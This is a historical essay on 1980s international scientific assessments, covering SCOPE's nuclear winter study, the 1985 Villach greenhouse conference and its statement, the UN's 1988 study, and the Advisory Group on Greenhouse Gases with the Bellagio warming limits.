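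Like ICSU, SCOPE had no member governments, so its scientists could start work without waiting for foreign ministries to agree on a question. This was an advantage for a study of nuclear war in the early 1980s.

### How SCOPE made a report

In June 1982 SCOPE's general assembly met in Ottawa and concluded that the risk of nuclear war "overshadows all other hazards to humanity and its habitat". That September ICSU's general assembly asked for a special committee to study the effects. It wanted an "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable" report, according to SCOPE's *Foreword* to the finished report. The project became known as ENUWAR, from "environmental effects of nuclear war".

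A steering committee of nine people from eight countries, including the Soviet Union, ran the study and recruited the scientists. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, its chairman, Sir Frederick Warner, was also SCOPE's treasurer. The Royal Society in London paid for a small coordinating office at the University of Essex.

The scientists volunteered their time, but they needed money for travel, workshops, secretaries and research assistants. The first grants came from ICSU and from SCOPE, which drew on contributions from its 36 member academies. Five American foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, gave larger grants. National academies hosted many of the workshops, with the Soviet academy hosting in Leningrad and the Indian academy in New Delhi. Other meetings took place in Paris, Hiroshima and Tokyo, Delft, Toronto, Caracas and Melbourne.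 The participants tried to reach a consensus at a final workshop in Essex.

Small teams wrote the volumes, and many colleagues contributed to the analysis and review. Where the scientists still disagreed, the authors tried to describe the disagreement and suggest research that might settle it. They had agreed at the start to leave out public policy. Wiley published the technical results in two volumes totalling 882 pages, and the steering committee commissioned a shorter third volume for general readers.

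### The carbon dioxide assessment

SCOPE already had experience with carbon. It published *The Global Carbon Cycle* in 1979, with Bolin among the editors, and *Carbon Cycle Modelling*, which he edited, in 1981. For this work, scientists estimated how much carbon the air, oceans, soils and living things hold, and how fast it moves between them. Forecasting carbon dioxide levels requires these estimates, because only part of what people emit stays in the air.

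The bigger assessment grew out of the first Villach workshop in October 1980, which Bolin chaired. Physicists, chemists, meteorologists and geographers combined their separate work on the problem. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who took part, recalled in an interview with the International Science Council that it was the meeting where "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". Few people outside the meeting saw the results. On the train home, Bolin and some of the others decided they needed a broader, deeper analysis involving more countries. UNEP soon initiated one and paid for the work in Stockholm.

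The result was *The Greenhouse Effect, Climatic Change, and Ecosystems* (1986), a book of more than 500 pages that Bolin edited with Bo Döös, Jill Jäger and Richard Warrick. It opens with a synthesis of existing knowledge by three of the editors. The second chapter treats emissions as a function of future energy developments. The amount of warming therefore depended partly on what people would choose to burn, which no atmospheric model could predict.

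In the second of the International Science Council's two accounts, SCOPE summarised the findings of the 1985 Villach conference in this book. In the first, the conference met to discuss an assessment that UNEP had already initiated. Both can be right, because the Stockholm work came first, the conference followed in October 1985, and the book appeared in 1986. The Villach participants agreed that greenhouse gases could warm the Earth by several degrees, with serious consequences.

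The International Science Council calls the book the first comprehensive international assessment of how greenhouse gases affect the environment. The claim to be first rests largely on the word "comprehensive", since the IIASA workshop of 1978 had already covered several of the same subjects. The Council also credits the book and the conference with being the first to attribute the rise in carbon dioxide to human activities, but the experts in Geneva had done so in 1979.

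The advice to governments does seem new. According to the Council, the SCOPE volume called on governments to consider action, and even a "global convention", to prevent too much warming. The scientists working on nuclear war avoided such advice, and probably had to, because they needed the Soviet and American academies to work together and nuclear strategy was the subject most likely to divide them.

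The Council says the carbon dioxide volume shaped the climate recommendations in the Brundtland Report, a UN commission's 1987 report on environment and development. The IPCC (1990) cited the volume in its first scientific assessment, and Nilsson (1992) wrote *Greenhouse Earth* to explain the findings of SCOPE and the IPCC to non-experts.

### How smoke could cool the ground

For 37 years after Hiroshima, scientists studying the effects of nuclear war paid little attention to smoke. They focused on radiation sickness in 1945, long-range fallout in the 1950s, the electromagnetic pulse in the early 1960s and damage to the ozone layer in the 1970s. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences thought the dust that explosions would raise might cool the planet by about 1°C.

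Then the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences commissioned a set of papers on nuclear war for its journal *Ambio*. Paul Crutzen and John Birks were supposed to write about the ozone layer and regional air quality. While working on this, they realised that burning cities and forests would put huge amounts of dark smoke into the air, which might change the weather. Their paper appeared in 1982, shortly before SCOPE's assembly met in Ottawa.

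Nuclear winter would begin with fires. In the mid-1980s NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about 24,000 strategic and theatre warheads. SCOPE's *Executive Summary* treats as plausible a war in which about half of them exploded. Such a war could start thousands of intense fires at almost the same time, each covering up to a few hundred square kilometres. The worst city fires of the Second World War covered 10 to 30 square kilometres.

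The effect on the climate would depend as much on which materials burned as on how much burned. Black carbon, or soot, is the component of smoke that absorbs sunlight best. It makes up about a tenth of the smoke from forest fires, a quarter to a third of the smoke from wood and paper in cities, and can be half or more of the smoke from oil, plastics and asphalt. Cities and refineries were therefore the most dangerous targets for the climate. The authors assumed that rain would wash out 30 to 50 per cent of the smoke on the first day, leaving 50 to 150 million tonnes in the air, including about 30 million tonnes of soot.

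Soot in the upper air has roughly the opposite effect of a greenhouse gas. It absorbs sunlight but has a comparatively small effect on infrared radiation, so the ground keeps losing heat while receiving much less sunlight. If 30 million tonnes of soot spread over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, the sunlight reaching the ground would fall by at least 90 per cent.

Under dense smoke in spring or summer, continental interiors could become 20 to 40°C colder than normal within a few days. Average summer temperatures in the northern middle latitudes could fall to autumn or early winter levels for weeks. A war in winter would do less harm at first, and in many places the cold might be hard to tell from that of a severe winter.

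Sunlight would also heat the smoke and make it rise, in some cases into the stratosphere, where rain could not remove it. Warm, smoky air above colder air near the ground would suppress rising currents and the rain they bring. Smoke that rose high enough could stay there for a year or more and cool the whole planet by several degrees. The summer monsoon, the main source of water for much subtropical farming, could weaken or fail.

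### From one column of air to 300 scientists

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, were the first to work through the climate effects of nuclear war in detail. They published their results in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that land in the northern hemisphere could cool by as much as 25 to 30°C after a war involving thousands of megatons, according to the United Nations' *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War* (1988). The phrase "nuclear winter" comes from this work.

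TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air. Such a model can calculate how much sunlight a layer of smoke absorbs and how cold the ground below gets, but it has no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and cannot include the warmth that oceans supply to nearby land. The five scientists acknowledged these limits, called their estimates "necessarily uncertain", noted that nobody could do the experiment, and asked others to examine the work critically.

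ENUWAR was in part a response to that request, though SCOPE had started planning it before the TTAPS paper appeared. Harwell and Harwell (1986) report in *Nuclear Famine* that about 100 physical and atmospheric scientists and 200 agricultural and ecological scientists from more than 30 countries took part over two years. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) worked with the Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgy Golitsyn on the atmospheric volume, *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. One of the main authors, Michael MacCracken, came from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The team looked for a "middle ground" between the mildest and the worst cases.

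Three of the six people who prepared the atmospheric volume had helped to create the hypothesis they were assessing: Crutzen, and Ackerman and Turco from TTAPS. Other assessments offer some protection against that bias. The US Department of Defense, which had little reason to want the hypothesis confirmed, commissioned one from the National Research Council. The Council's committee stressed the uncertainties but still found a clear possibility of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone. The Royal Society of Canada carried out another. Turco's *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* described the findings of both as similar to SCOPE's. Turco was hardly neutral, but the American committee's published conclusion supports his description.

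### Food

SCOPE's biologists went much further than the other groups in working out what darkness and cold would do to people who were nowhere near an explosion. Cropper and Harwell (1985), in *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, assumed for one set of calculations that farming and food imports stopped for a year. They asked how long each country could live on the food it had in store:

T = F / (N × D)

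Here T is the number of days before food runs out, F is the stored food in kilocalories, N is the number of people and D is what each person eats in a day. They took 2,000 kilocalories a day as the minimum for an extended period, with 1,500 from cereals. They studied 15 countries in detail, which had about 63 per cent of the world's population, and used a simpler model for 120 more.

Their figures allow a rough comparison for cereals alone. Just before a harvest, India had about 10.8 million tonnes of grain for 725 million people, enough for 34 days. The United States had 78 million tonnes for 234 million people, enough for about two years. If bombs destroyed people and grain in equal proportion, as Cropper and Harwell assumed for the countries at war, the remaining grain would last the survivors just as long. People in India could therefore have starved because of a war their country took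 no part in.

These calculations optimistically assume that nobody feeds grain to animals and that each country distributes its food perfectly, giving none to people whom its stores cannot support for the whole year. Cropper and Harwell thought more realistic assumptions would mean significantly fewer survivors. They did not try to predict how frightened and hungry people would behave. Leaf (1986), in *Food and Nutrition in the Aftermath of Nuclear War*, estimated that world cereal stores had recently held about two months' supply.

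Cropper and Harwell concluded that food shortage could kill more people than any other single effect of a nuclear war. For comparison, SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* includes a World Health Organization calculation of about 1.1 billion deaths from the direct effects in a severe case with attacks on cities worldwide. ENUWAR's steering committee wrote that the indirect effects could matter more to the world than the explosions. It added that damage to farming and food distribution would endanger a large share of humanity even if the climate did not change.

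### Assessing a war that had not happened

Nobody had observed a nuclear winter, and whether one occurred would depend on decisions by a few governments. The steering committee therefore separated uncertainty about human behaviour from uncertainty about nature. The number of weapons, their targets, the season and the reactions of survivors all depend on human behaviour, and the committee regarded any detailed account of a future war as highly speculative. Wherever possible, its scientists began with a physical quantity, such as a given mass of smoke entering the atmosphere. Many different wars could produce the same amount of smoke, and once it was in the air, its effects depended on radiation, wind and rain.

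Climate modellers had taken a similar approach to carbon dioxide. They could not know how much coal people would burn in the next century, so they asked how much warmer the Earth would get if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In a 1967 study, the answer was about 2°C.

Scientists could also check some of the steps separately. They could burn materials in a laboratory and measure how much light the smoke absorbed. Dust and smoke from natural forest fires sometimes cool the ground by several degrees during the day, and the UN's experts later reported that the models reproduced this cooling well. Nobody had anything comparable to measure for the risk of a machine escaping human control.

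Physics alone could not predict how a nuclear war would affect human societies. The steering committee declined to give a single estimate of those effects because there were too many possible combinations of damage and no precedent for any of them. Ecologists had a similar problem. Hutchinson, Harwell and colleagues (1985) wrote in *Additional Potential Effects of Nuclear War on Ecological Systems* that they lacked experiments on the stresses that plants and animals would face.

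### How cold, and how much soot

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*. They had used a three-dimensional model that included winds and the moderating effect of the oceans. Their results were much milder than those of TTAPS, closer to a sudden autumn than a winter.

The UN's experts largely accepted this correction. They reported in 1988 that newer models showed an average cooling of 5 to 20°C in the middle latitudes of northern continents within two weeks of a nuclear war in summer, with larger drops in some central areas. They also avoided the term "nuclear winter" as far as they could, because most of the planet would not freeze.

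They did not accept that milder cooling made the danger small. A short cold spell at the wrong point in the growing season can ruin a crop. Scientists at an ENUWAR workshop in Moscow in 1988 presented work suggesting that rainfall over land in temperate and tropical regions might fall by as much as 80 per cent. Countries would also still lose their imports of food and fertiliser. These are good reasons to fear famine, but they don't support the earlier prediction of a hemisphere frozen for months.

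The doubts about soot were harder to settle. Nobody had measured the smoke from fires as large as those in the scenarios, so scientists had to extrapolate from much smaller ones. SCOPE described its assumption about how much smoke the rain would remove as a major uncertainty in every assessment. It also expected soot particles to clump together in dense plumes, but in many cases it could not tell whether this would make the smoke absorb more or less light.

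By 1988 the figure of 150 million tonnes of smoke looked like the upper end of the range. But measurements suggested that burning oil and plastics gave off substantially more smoke than scientists had thought, and that smoke from cities might absorb up to three times as much sunlight as in some earlier calculations. The UN's experts judged that the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to overturn the general conclusions. They called the evidence "conclusive" that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of global environmental disruption, although they also described the models as highly simplified.

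### The General Assembly's study

The UN General Assembly had taken up the subject while ENUWAR was still under way. In December 1984, in resolution 39/148 F, it asked the Secretary-General to compile excerpts from the scientific studies. A year later, in resolution 40/152 G, it asked for a full study. The UN postponed the work because of a financial crisis, and the Assembly repeated its request in resolution 41/86 H of 4 December 1986.

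The Secretary-General appointed 11 experts from different countries, with the Australian scientist Henry Nix as chairman. They met three times between March 1987 and April 1988 and adopted their report by consensus. The UN issued it on 5 May 1988 as document A/43/351.

The group relied heavily on the scientific unions. Sune Bergström and Thomas Malone had served on ENUWAR's steering committee, and Golitsyn had worked on its atmospheric volume. The two groups held a joint workshop in Geneva in November 1987. Nix and his colleagues called the SCOPE report the "definitive study". They also consulted Schneider and noted that the World Climate Research Programme's scientific committee had reviewed the hypothesis twice. They concluded that the direct effects of a major war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that the indirect effects could kill billions.

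Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar saw the report as a strong argument for sharp cuts in nuclear weapons, but added that the findings were the experts' own. On 7 December 1988 the General Assembly adopted resolution 43/78 D (reprinted in United Nations, 1989), which commended the report to all member states and invited their views by September 1989. Egypt, Finland and Poland were among the governments that replied.

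The UN resolution asked governments for comments on the study, so a contributor to The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter* claimed too much in arguing that the UN had settled the political issue by accepting the study without dissent. Still, within six years of the paper in *Ambio*, scientists had raised with the world's governments a risk that nobody had ever observed.

ENUWAR's steering committee had recommended that an international group of scientists periodically reappraise the findings and inform governments and citizens. Climate scientists made a similar request at Villach in 1985, and by the end of 1988 governments had created a standing panel on climate change, but they created none on nuclear winter. In October 2024 the General Assembly was voting on whether to commission an updated study of the effects of nuclear war, and the proposal faced opposition, according to PassBlue's *We Need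 to Know Much More About the Nasty Effects of Nuclear War* (2024). The Assembly approved the study that December.

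## The Villach conference of October 1985

Between 1980 and 1985, WMO, UNEP and ICSU held three meetings in Villach, Austria. At the first two, scientists asked for more research. At the third, they told governments that policy would affect how fast the world warmed and raised the possibility of a treaty, even though their estimate of how much warming to expect had barely changed.

### The meetings of 1980 and 1983

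The library record of WMO's *On the assessment of the role of CO² on climate variations* (1981) dates the first meeting to November 1980, though the International Science Council gives October. The sponsors wanted a careful assessment of carbon dioxide to guide their own work and to advise governments. Franz (1997) reports in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* that the participants thought serious effects were likely enough to justify an international research programme, but that it was too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide.

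In 1983 the sponsors brought biologists and climate modellers together to discuss how sensitive ecosystems and societies were to climate. The biologists needed to know what the models could predict so they could design their studies around it, and the modellers needed to know which features of the climate mattered most to living things.

Bolin and three other scientists reported on progress since 1980. They now believed that the air had held less carbon dioxide before industrialisation than they had assumed, which put the increase so far at 22 to 31 per cent. They still expected 430 to 450 parts per million by 2025. The actual figure was about 425, according to *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025), a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays. The models still showed a warming of 1.5 to 4°C if carbon dioxide doubled, but the scientists warned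 that the true range might be wider, because the models left out some possibly important feedbacks. The participants again recommended more research.

### The week at Villach

The third meeting ran from 9 to 15 October 1985. The title of the 1980 meeting had named only carbon dioxide, and the organisers added "other greenhouse gases" for this one. Franz, drawing on the official report, counts 89 participants from 29 countries, rich and poor, and from the three sponsoring organisations. Maunder, the only New Zealander there, recalls in *Climate Change and Villach* a hundred experts from thirty countries, but these are probably round figures.

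The participants attended in a personal capacity. WMO and UNEP mostly chose people who worked for governments or had government contracts, while ICSU mostly chose academics. The organisers asked all of them to set aside their countries' policies and consider the problem globally. The group included climate scientists, as well as engineers and biologists who had done little work on climate.

James Bruce, who ran Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service, chaired the conference. He asked the participants to agree on the state of the science and then recommend action by countries and international agencies. The sponsors wanted recommendations too. Tolba, UNEP's director, called for a wider debate on the costs and benefits of a radical shift away from fossil fuels. James Dooge, speaking for ICSU, hoped the conference would provide a sound basis for policy. WMO's representative, Donald Smith, was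 more cautious and mainly wanted a clear statement of current knowledge. The organisers had also commissioned a keynote paper on policy, Clark's *On the Practical Implications of the Carbon Dioxide Question*, about how to choose a strategy when the timing and size of the warming are uncertain.

The participants spent only one day on scientific presentations and debate. They already had the SCOPE assessment from Stockholm, and Bruce recalled very little dissent from its findings. That left most of the week for discussing what to do.

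### The other greenhouse gases

Carbon dioxide is by far the most plentiful greenhouse gas that people emit. But the air already contains so much of it that it absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths where it is most effective, so each extra tonne has less effect than the one before. Methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans) absorb partly at other wavelengths, where more radiation was still escaping to space, so a small amount of these gases can have a large effect.

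Near the end of the Stockholm assessment, a paper by Ramanathan and colleagues (1985) became available. By Bolin's account, it showed that greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide were as important as carbon dioxide itself. The scientists at Villach concluded that these other gases were already almost as important, and that all greenhouse gases combined could have the same effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide as early as 2030. Bruce called this the biggest buzz of the conference.

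Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who had also served on the steering committee of the nuclear winter study, told the conference that the other gases had contributed about half as much warming as carbon dioxide. His figure covered only the warming up to then, so it can look lower even if the other gases' contribution was catching up with carbon dioxide's.

A simplified calculation with round numbers, which is only an illustration and not the method the scientists used, shows why the date moved so far. The warming effect of carbon dioxide depends on the logarithm of its concentration, so growth by a constant percentage adds the same amount of warming influence, or "forcing", every year. In 1985 the air held about 346 parts per million. Doubling a pre-industrial level of 275 would give 550. At 0.5 per cent growth a year, carbon dioxide alone would take

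ln(550/346) / ln(1.005) ≈ 93 years

to get there. Now suppose the other gases together add as much forcing each year as carbon dioxide does. The total then grows twice as fast and reaches the same level in about 46 years. The table also gives the result for 0.4 per cent, the growth rate that the experts in Geneva had used in 1979.

| Growth in carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide alone | With equal forcing from other gases |
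|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 93 years (2078) | 46 years (early 2030s) |
| 0.4% a year | 116 years (2101) | 58 years (2043) |

The dates are sensitive to the growth rate. Carbon dioxide had risen from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 343 in 1984, an average of only about 0.33 per cent a year, and that rate would make every date later. The calculation also ignores whatever the other gases had added before 1985, which would make the dates in the last column earlier. Including the other gases halves the waiting time at any growth rate, provided their effect matches that of carbon dioxide.

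Scientists had published papers on the warming effect of gases other than carbon dioxide by 1975. In 1983 a US National Research Council report argued that research and policy should not focus on carbon dioxide alone, and that countries might find it easier to agree on the other gases. But most people still treated warming as a problem of carbon dioxide and energy, and many of the engineers and biologists at Villach had not heard the argument before.

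### Two publications

This work produced two publications, which later writers often confuse. WMO's *Report of the International Conference on the Assessment of the Role* (1986) is the 78-page official record of the meeting. The SCOPE volume is the much longer scientific assessment. The American Institute of Physics calls the SCOPE volume the report of the conference, although scientists did most of the work for it before the conference met.

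The call to consider a global convention comes from the conference statement. The International Science Council attributes it to the SCOPE volume, which is an understandable confusion because the editors printed the statement at the front of that volume.

The SCOPE assessment estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 5.5°C and raise sea level by 20 to 165 centimetres. The conference participants lowered the top of these ranges to 4.5°C and 140 centimetres. They were also more careful about past warming. They considered it consistent with the increase in greenhouse gases, but wrote that nobody could attribute it to those gases alone "in a scientifically rigorous manner".

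### The conference statement

According to the statement's best-known sentence, as quoted by the American Institute of Physics, a rise in global mean temperature "could occur which is greater than any in man's history" in the first half of the twenty-first century. Agrawala quotes it with "would" instead of "could". The German version in the German Environment Agency's chronicle, *Villach Konferenz Ereignis*, is closer to "would", since it describes such a warming as something to be expected.

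The SCOPE volume has "could", and that is the version to trust. "Could" also fits the rest of the statement better, because the participants were describing a risk, and "would" turns the sentence into a forecast. They wrote that the equivalent of a doubling might come as early as 2030. Their range of 1.5 to 4.5°C was for the planet at equilibrium, after the oceans had adjusted to the change in the air, which takes decades. Even if the gases reached that level in 2030, the full warming would come later.

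They expected the warming to have profound effects on ecosystems, farming, water supplies and sea ice. From this they drew three general conclusions, which the post on All Our Yesterdays reproduces.

The first is about planning. Engineers design dams, irrigation schemes and sea walls to last for decades, and they use old weather records to decide how large or strong these should be. The participants wrote that the past was "no longer a good assumption" for such decisions and that people urgently needed better estimates of the future climate. This advice would have been useful even to a government that did not intend to cut emissions.

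Many observers credit Bruce with this point. An Alberta provincial official had asked him whether the government was wasting money rescuing farms from drought if the area was going to be dry in future. According to Bruce, the other participants also came to see that people around the world were making decisions that assumed a stable climate.

The second conclusion links climate change to acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. Burning less coal and oil to reduce acid rain would also reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and releasing fewer CFCs would both protect the ozone layer and slow warming. Governments could therefore act on climate change for reasons they already accepted.

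In the third, the participants wrote that some warming now appeared inevitable because of past emissions, but that policies on energy conservation, fossil fuels and other greenhouse gases could "profoundly" affect how fast and how far it went. They asked governments to consider the findings when planning their economies and controlling emissions. They did not propose an emissions limit or a date for reaching one.

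The participants were even more hesitant about a treaty, and their recommendations would not have committed governments to negotiate anything. They asked WMO, UNEP and ICSU to make sure that scientists assessed the subject periodically, and to set up a small task force, which became the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Its jobs would include initiating consideration of a global convention "if necessary".

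### How much of this was new

Franz compares the 1985 findings with those of earlier assessments, and the temperature estimates turn out to be almost the same.

| Assessment | Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | |
| Villach, 1980 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Cooperate on research; too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide |
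| Villach, 1983 | 1.5 to 4°C, possibly wider | Study the effects further |
| SCOPE assessment | 1.5 to 5.5°C | Data on other gases too poor to decide how to limit them |
| Villach, 1985 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Use the findings in policy; consider a convention if necessary |

For carbon dioxide alone, the SCOPE scientists expected somewhat slower growth than the 1980 meeting had. Their highest scenario reached a doubling around 2050 and their lowest only after 2100. Researchers now understood the carbon cycle better and had more confidence in their results, but the estimated warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C was the same as in 1979, so it gave no new reason for alarm.

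The expected date of the warming had changed much more. Jill Jäger, one of the editors of the SCOPE volume, recalled that once the scientists had counted all the gases, they expected significant changes within 30 to 50 years instead of late in the next century. She described realising that this could happen in their own lifetimes. Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer who joined the discussions soon afterwards, saw that even the lowest projections would transform his field.

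Franz thinks greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide mattered chiefly because they gave people a reason to act quickly. If these gases had changed how people understood the problem, the later debate should have involved cattle ranchers and rice growers, whose work produces methane, but she found no sign of them. Officials and campaigners soon went back to arguing about carbon dioxide and fossil fuels.

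### Why the scientists gave advice

It helped that the participants had no government instructions and did not have to worry about whether a particular legislature would accept their conclusions. By contrast, Congress had authorised the National Research Council's 1983 report in a law about carbon-intensive fuels, and the Department of Energy was the main agency managing the research. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on the report, explained that this was why carbon dioxide was its "protagonist". The report also advised against quick action on fossil fuels.

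But the same three organisations had sponsored the 1980 meeting, where the scientists asked only for research. Independence from governments allowed the participants in 1985 to give bolder advice, but it does not explain why they gave it then. They were also under some outside pressure, since the sponsors had invited them and two of the three had pressed for advice on policy.

Malone had played a leading part in the 1983 report, and in 1984 he told Congress that the right attitude was "caution not panic". At the end of the Villach conference he announced that he had reversed his position. He now thought it was time to begin "the long, tedious and sensitive task" of drafting a treaty on greenhouse gases, climate and energy.

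Malone called the importance of the other gases a surprise, but the 1983 American report had already included them. He also mentioned better climate models, new work on ecosystems and the recent agreement on ozone, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments had adopted in March 1985. The 1983 report had named the ozone layer as a problem on which countries needed decades to make even modest progress. After the convention, it would have been difficult to go on believing that such treaties were almost impossible.

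Tolba drew the same lesson. His staff had helped governments reach the ozone agreement and wanted to continue in that role. The science also overlapped, since most of the gases that could damage the ozone layer were greenhouse gases, as UNEP noted in a paper on the ozone layer. The blog All Our Yesterdays also cites the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which may have given atmospheric scientists more credibility with politicians. That could help explain why politicians listened later, but Malone's remarks are better evidence of the treaty's effect on the scientists themselves.

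### How the conclusions spread

Although the participants had recommended telling the public more about greenhouse gases, the organisers did not try to publicise the conference, and the press took no notice. According to Bruce, WMO and UNEP used the report mainly internally, to plan their own work on climate. The sponsors' standing mattered most here, because the organisations that had commissioned the report were also its readers. A group of academics with the same findings would have had to persuade someone to read them. The IPCC later wrote in the preface to one of its volumes that the sponsors' joint efforts "reached a decision stage" at the 1985 conference.

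The Villach findings also spread through personal contacts. Gordon Goodman, who had been at Villach, advised the Brundtland Commission on energy, and several people who knew the work credit him with drafting the climate passages of its 1987 report. Those passages rely almost entirely on the Villach findings. The publisher reprinted the Brundtland Report twelve times in three years, and as a result far more people read the conclusions there than in the WMO's 78-page report.

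In Australia, a government scientist briefed federal and state environment ministers on the Villach findings in June 1986. The ministers had not discussed the subject at their meetings for about five years. In West Germany, the climatologist Egon Degens took part in discussions with the German Physical Society after returning from Villach, and the society published a warning of "climate catastrophe" that November. German newspapers illustrated the warning with pictures of Cologne Cathedral under water. But the society had been studying climate change since the early 1980s and might well have published something similar without Degens.

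The British climatologist Tom Wigley, who had helped prepare the 1983 review, thought the whole story was "grossly exaggerated" and called the conference a "waffly non-event". The All Our Yesterdays post found support for this in the British archives, which suggest that the conference made little difference in Britain. Wigley has a point about the text, which contains many conditions and little that was new to specialists. He is less convincing about its influence outside Britain, because the Brundtland Report and the Australian briefing clearly drew on it. The journalist Fred Pearce, whom All Our Yesterdays quotes, asked whether the cause was "atmospheric chemistry or personal chemistry", and the second seems to better explain how the conclusions spread.

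Officials from the US Department of Energy returned from the conference and complained loudly that the Villach group was not representative enough to dictate the terms of international action. They thought the report was inadequate because government officials had not prepared it.

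## The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, 1986 to 1990

The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), the task force that the scientists at Villach had asked for, first met at WMO's headquarters in Geneva on 1 and 2 July 1986, within nine months of the Villach conference. Its members knew the subject as well as anyone, and WMO, UNEP and ICSU supported them, but by June 1987 governments had asked for a different kind of body.

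### Members and tasks

Agrawala lists six members and says that each of the three sponsors nominated two experts. *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU* (Potter 1986) lists seven. Potter's list is the better evidence because he directed WMO's World Climate Programme department and wrote soon after the first meeting, but he did not explain why there were seven members if each sponsor nominated two.

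Kenneth Hare, a Canadian climatologist, chaired the group. Its members included Bolin; Golitsyn, who had worked on SCOPE's nuclear winter study; Syukuro Manabe, who built climate models in the United States; Mohamed Kassas, an Egyptian ecologist; and Gordon Goodman, the British head of the Beijer Institute in Stockholm. Agrawala leaves out the American geographer Gilbert White (a different person from Robert White, who chaired the 1979 conference).

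The group had two tasks. Every two years it would review international and regional studies of greenhouse gases, and from time to time it would assess how fast the gases were increasing and what the effects were. At Villach the scientists had also wanted the task force to start discussion of a treaty if necessary, but Potter did not list that among its tasks. The members still recommended using energy more efficiently and finding substitutes for CFCs, and they thought countries should consider agreements to control CFCs. They also wanted studies of how warming would affect regions such as the Great Lakes and the Arctic.

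### No budget and no duty to report

Agrawala thinks the sponsors, WMO, UNEP and ICSU, set up the AGGG too hastily in their euphoria after Villach. Its members did not have to report to any government or to the sponsors' governing bodies, or take direction from those bodies. One close observer compared them to private consultants to the heads of the three organizations. WMO's Congress could have acted on their findings, but the AGGG had no formal way to submit anything to it. Officials who would have to carry out any climate policy had little idea what the group was doing.

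Bolin told Agrawala that he had been "very ambivalent" about the AGGG's work because it had "no money and no muscle". Its members therefore turned to private foundations for funding, and the American Institute of Physics adds that they got much of their advice from people who already wanted policies to limit warming. This made some officials suspect that the group was partisan. SCOPE had also taken foundation money for its nuclear winter study, but its scientists had agreed to leave policy out.

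The group's small size was another difficulty. Climate change involves many disciplines, each with its own disputes, and one policy expert argued that seven people could not credibly speak for all of them, however good their credentials.

### Villach and Bellagio, 1987

At the first meeting Goodman proposed two workshops on how governments might respond to climate change, and he later got the Rockefeller Brothers Fund to pay for them. He organised them with two American scientists, George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center and Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning organisation. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer suggests that the AGGG's main accomplishment was perhaps to give this more activist group official auspices.

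Franz names seven more people on the steering committee, including Bolin, Hare and Jill Jäger. Three of the AGGG's seven members therefore helped plan the workshops. Agrawala stresses that many members were too busy to have much control over them, and that the recommendations did not come from the AGGG. But the AGGG received the workshop report in late 1987 and based its own plans on it.

The first workshop took place in Villach from 28 September to 2 October 1987, but it was separate from the earlier series of meetings there. Fifty scientists and technical experts from 11 countries discussed what rising concentrations of greenhouse gases would mean for different regions. Twenty participants had written papers, which other experts reviewed only afterwards.

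The second workshop, in Bellagio, Italy, from 9 to 13 November, was about policy. Fourteen people joined the steering committee, including officials from the Swedish and German cabinet offices, American and Dutch environment officials, and members of campaigning organisations. The World Meteorological Organization published a 53-page report on the two workshops.

### How they arrived at the limits

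Participants at Bellagio asked how much climate change ecosystems and societies could tolerate. They proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Plants, animals and people can adapt more easily when change is slow.

The temperature limit came mainly from research on trees. A forest moves when seeds take root beyond one edge and trees at the opposite edge die without being replaced. If the zone with a suitable climate moves faster than a species can spread, trees at the warm edge die before new ones have grown at the cold edge, and the forest shrinks. Some scientists had studied how quickly particular species could migrate, and the group took 0.1°C per decade as a pace that ecosystems could follow.

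The participants looked at how well countries could cope with rising seas. Vellinga, the coastal engineer, drew on the long Dutch experience of managing them.

The temperature limit was close to the rate of warming the world had already experienced. Experts meeting in Toronto the next year put the warming of the previous century at 0.7°C, or 0.07°C per decade. They expected another 1.5 to 4.5°C by the middle of the next century, which works out at roughly 0.24 to 0.73°C per decade. These rates were probably too high, because the Villach range described eventual warming, a distinction that Potter's notice had also blurred. But even half of the lowest rate would have exceeded the limit. The sea-level limit was looser. The most likely rise, about 30 centimetres by mid-century, comes to 48 millimetres per decade, just inside the upper figure.

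The participants then worked out what the limits would mean for emissions. They assumed that countries would make the cuts in CFC production already required of them. To hold warming to 0.2°C per decade, on a scenario for the middle latitudes, emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide would have to fall by 50 to 66 per cent, which they thought existing technology could achieve. To get down to 0.1°C, carbon dioxide emissions might also have to fall by as much as 66 per cent. They listed five ways to do this:

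- using energy more efficiently;
- switching to other sources of energy;
- burning fuels that release less carbon dioxide;
- reversing deforestation;
- disposing of carbon dioxide in the deep ocean.

They concluded that the stricter limit was out of reach without large cuts in fossil fuel use.

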